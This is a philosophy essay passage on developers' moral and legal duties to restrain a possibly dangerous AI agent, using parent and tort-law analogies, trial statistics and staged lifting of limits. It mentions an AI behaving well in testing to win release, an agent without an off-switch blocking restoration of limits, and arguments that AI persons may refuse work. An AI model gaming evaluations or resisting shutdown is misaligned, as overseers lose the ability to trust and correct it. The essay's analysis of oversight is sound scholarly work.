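Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a robot with human-level intelligence and a capacity for joy and suffering. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the life he gave it.

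Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. The couple argue that he has had eight happy years and that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was 18. The killing is obviously monstrous, and Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creating a being does not entitle its creator to end its life. They think creators would owe such an AI more than they owe a human stranger, because the creators are responsible for its existence and for much of its character.

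On this view a developer resembles a parent or, if it controls the AI's whole world, a god. A mother owes her child more than she owes the neighbours, but she must also take reasonable care to stop him from injuring them, and her love for him does not excuse her from that duty. So although it may seem wrong for a creator to lock up its own creation for the benefit of strangers, the comparison with parents does not support that conclusion.

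Her love should affect how she controls him, and a creator's special obligations would likewise affect how it controls an agent. Suppose the developer could protect outsiders equally well by confining the waterworks agent completely or by monitoring it closely, but monitoring costs $1 million more. Outsiders would have no reason to prefer either option, but the agent would, and a creator that owes it special care may have to pay the extra million. The institution that held Nicholas Romeo had to give him training that would reduce the need to tie his arms. A developer should similarly try to make the limits it places on an agent unnecessary.

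Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that the comparison with parents weakens if the AI has mature judgment from the start. Parents have authority over children partly because children cannot yet look after themselves. A developer could not claim that kind of authority over an AI that understood its situation better than the developer did.

Designing an AI person to need no restraint may itself be wrong. Schwitzgebel argues in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* that developers should generally not design AI persons that always put human interests and goals first. A person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first, even if this harms somebody else. If so, a developer seems to face an unpleasant choice between building a servile person and confining a self-respecting one.

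A developer can aim for an AI that doesn't injure people wrongfully and still leave it free to refuse work or ask for better treatment. Schwitzgebel's standard is much more demanding, since he calls an AI safe only if people can rely on it never to act against human interests. Most self-respecting adults would fail that standard because they compete for jobs and refuse unreasonable requests, yet most of them never shut off a hospital's water to save themselves some trouble. The developer's method also matters, because explaining to an agent why hospitals need water respects its judgment in a way that deleting its objections does not.

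### How much can tort law show about morality?

Courts have reasons for their rules that have little to do with right and wrong, such as concerns about unlimited claims, unreliable evidence and who can insure. A passer-by who ignores a drowning woman usually breaks no legal duty, but hardly anyone thinks he behaved acceptably. Since the law can leave out an obvious moral duty, it may also impose duties that morality does not.

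Legal doctrine is therefore indirect evidence, and its strength depends on the reasons behind the doctrine. People would accept most of the reasons for step 2 even without a court: the developer created the danger, knows more about it than the people at risk, and can do something to control it. These reasons would apply whether the dangerous agent was a machine or a person. Strict liability is weaker evidence of a moral duty to restrain, because a court can make a careful zoo pay damages without finding that it should have done anything differently.

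Legal doctrine is far worse evidence about what the developer owes the AI. Courts worked out the duties of custodians over many disputes in which both sides could argue their case, but no AI has been able to bring a claim. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that an AI's legal status as property shows very little, and they compare the argument from that status to the defence of slavery. Chesterman warns that this comparison risks trivialising what human emancipation achieved, and it would be absurd for ordinary software such as a spreadsheet. But it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that legal status settles the moral question.

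The argument therefore supports a moral duty to outsiders better than it supports a moral permission to do whatever that duty seems to require.

### The developer that trusts its AI

Suppose the developer has worked with the waterworks agent for three years, and the agent has not misbehaved since those first fifty trials. The staff find it honest and considerate, and they want to lift every limit on it. They would give it access to live networks, stop monitoring it and remove the off-switch.

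If restraint is only a privilege, the developer may remove the limits tomorrow without running another test or explaining the decision to anyone. It makes no difference whether the developer has studied the agent carefully or just grown fond of it. People who depend on the waterworks may be frightened, but they have no claim that the developer keep the limits in place.

If restraint is a duty, the developer's sincere trust in the AI is not enough. The farmer with the smouldering hayrick did his best and was still liable. Before lifting each limit, the developer must have evidence that would satisfy a reasonable person that the remaining risk no longer justifies that limit. Negligence law doesn't require the developer to submit this evidence to anyone in advance, though a licensing law could. If a pumping station fails, the developer may have to produce the evidence in court.

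Three good years may be weaker evidence than they seem. If the agent has completed 1,000 realistic trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule lets the developer be about 95% confident that it fails in no more than 0.3% of such trials. An agent that does 10,000 jobs a year on live networks could still cause up to 30 shutdowns a year at that rate. To lower that limit to one shutdown a year, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

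Even 30,000 trials would prove little if the agent could tell them from real work. Bradley and Saad note that an AI could behave well in testing to win its release, much as a prisoner might follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims. The developer would need other evidence, for example from examining the agent's reasoning with a method the agent could not easily fool. The agent's promise to behave would also be some evidence if it had kept difficult promises before.

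The developer could also lift the limits one at a time. It might let the agent work on a single small waterworks while engineers watched, then on several, and only then stop the constant monitoring. It should remove the off-switch last, if at all, because without it the agent might be able to prevent the developer from restoring any of the other limits. The developer's willingness to take the risk does not justify skipping these steps, because the risk falls mainly on the people who drink the water.

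If the evidence becomes good enough, step 3 is no longer true, and the developer can free the agent without breaching its duty to anyone. If the agent is a person, the developer may have to free it, because danger was the reason for confining it. Kenneth Donaldson's hospital had no right to keep a harmless man who could live safely outside, and profit from a harmless AI's work would not give a developer the right to keep it confined.

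The hardest case is one in which the developer believes the agent is safe but cannot yet prove it. The people at risk can insist on more evidence, while the agent can ask how long it must wait for tests that only the developer can run. The developer should not decide this alone, because affection for the agent may make it too lenient and profit may bias it either way. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI system might do the reviews, and mention Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent but have little ability to act and few goals of its own. Somebody would first have to establish that the reviewer deserved trust. A human tribunal would be slower and would probably understand the agent less well, but both the agent and the water companies' customers could put their case to it.
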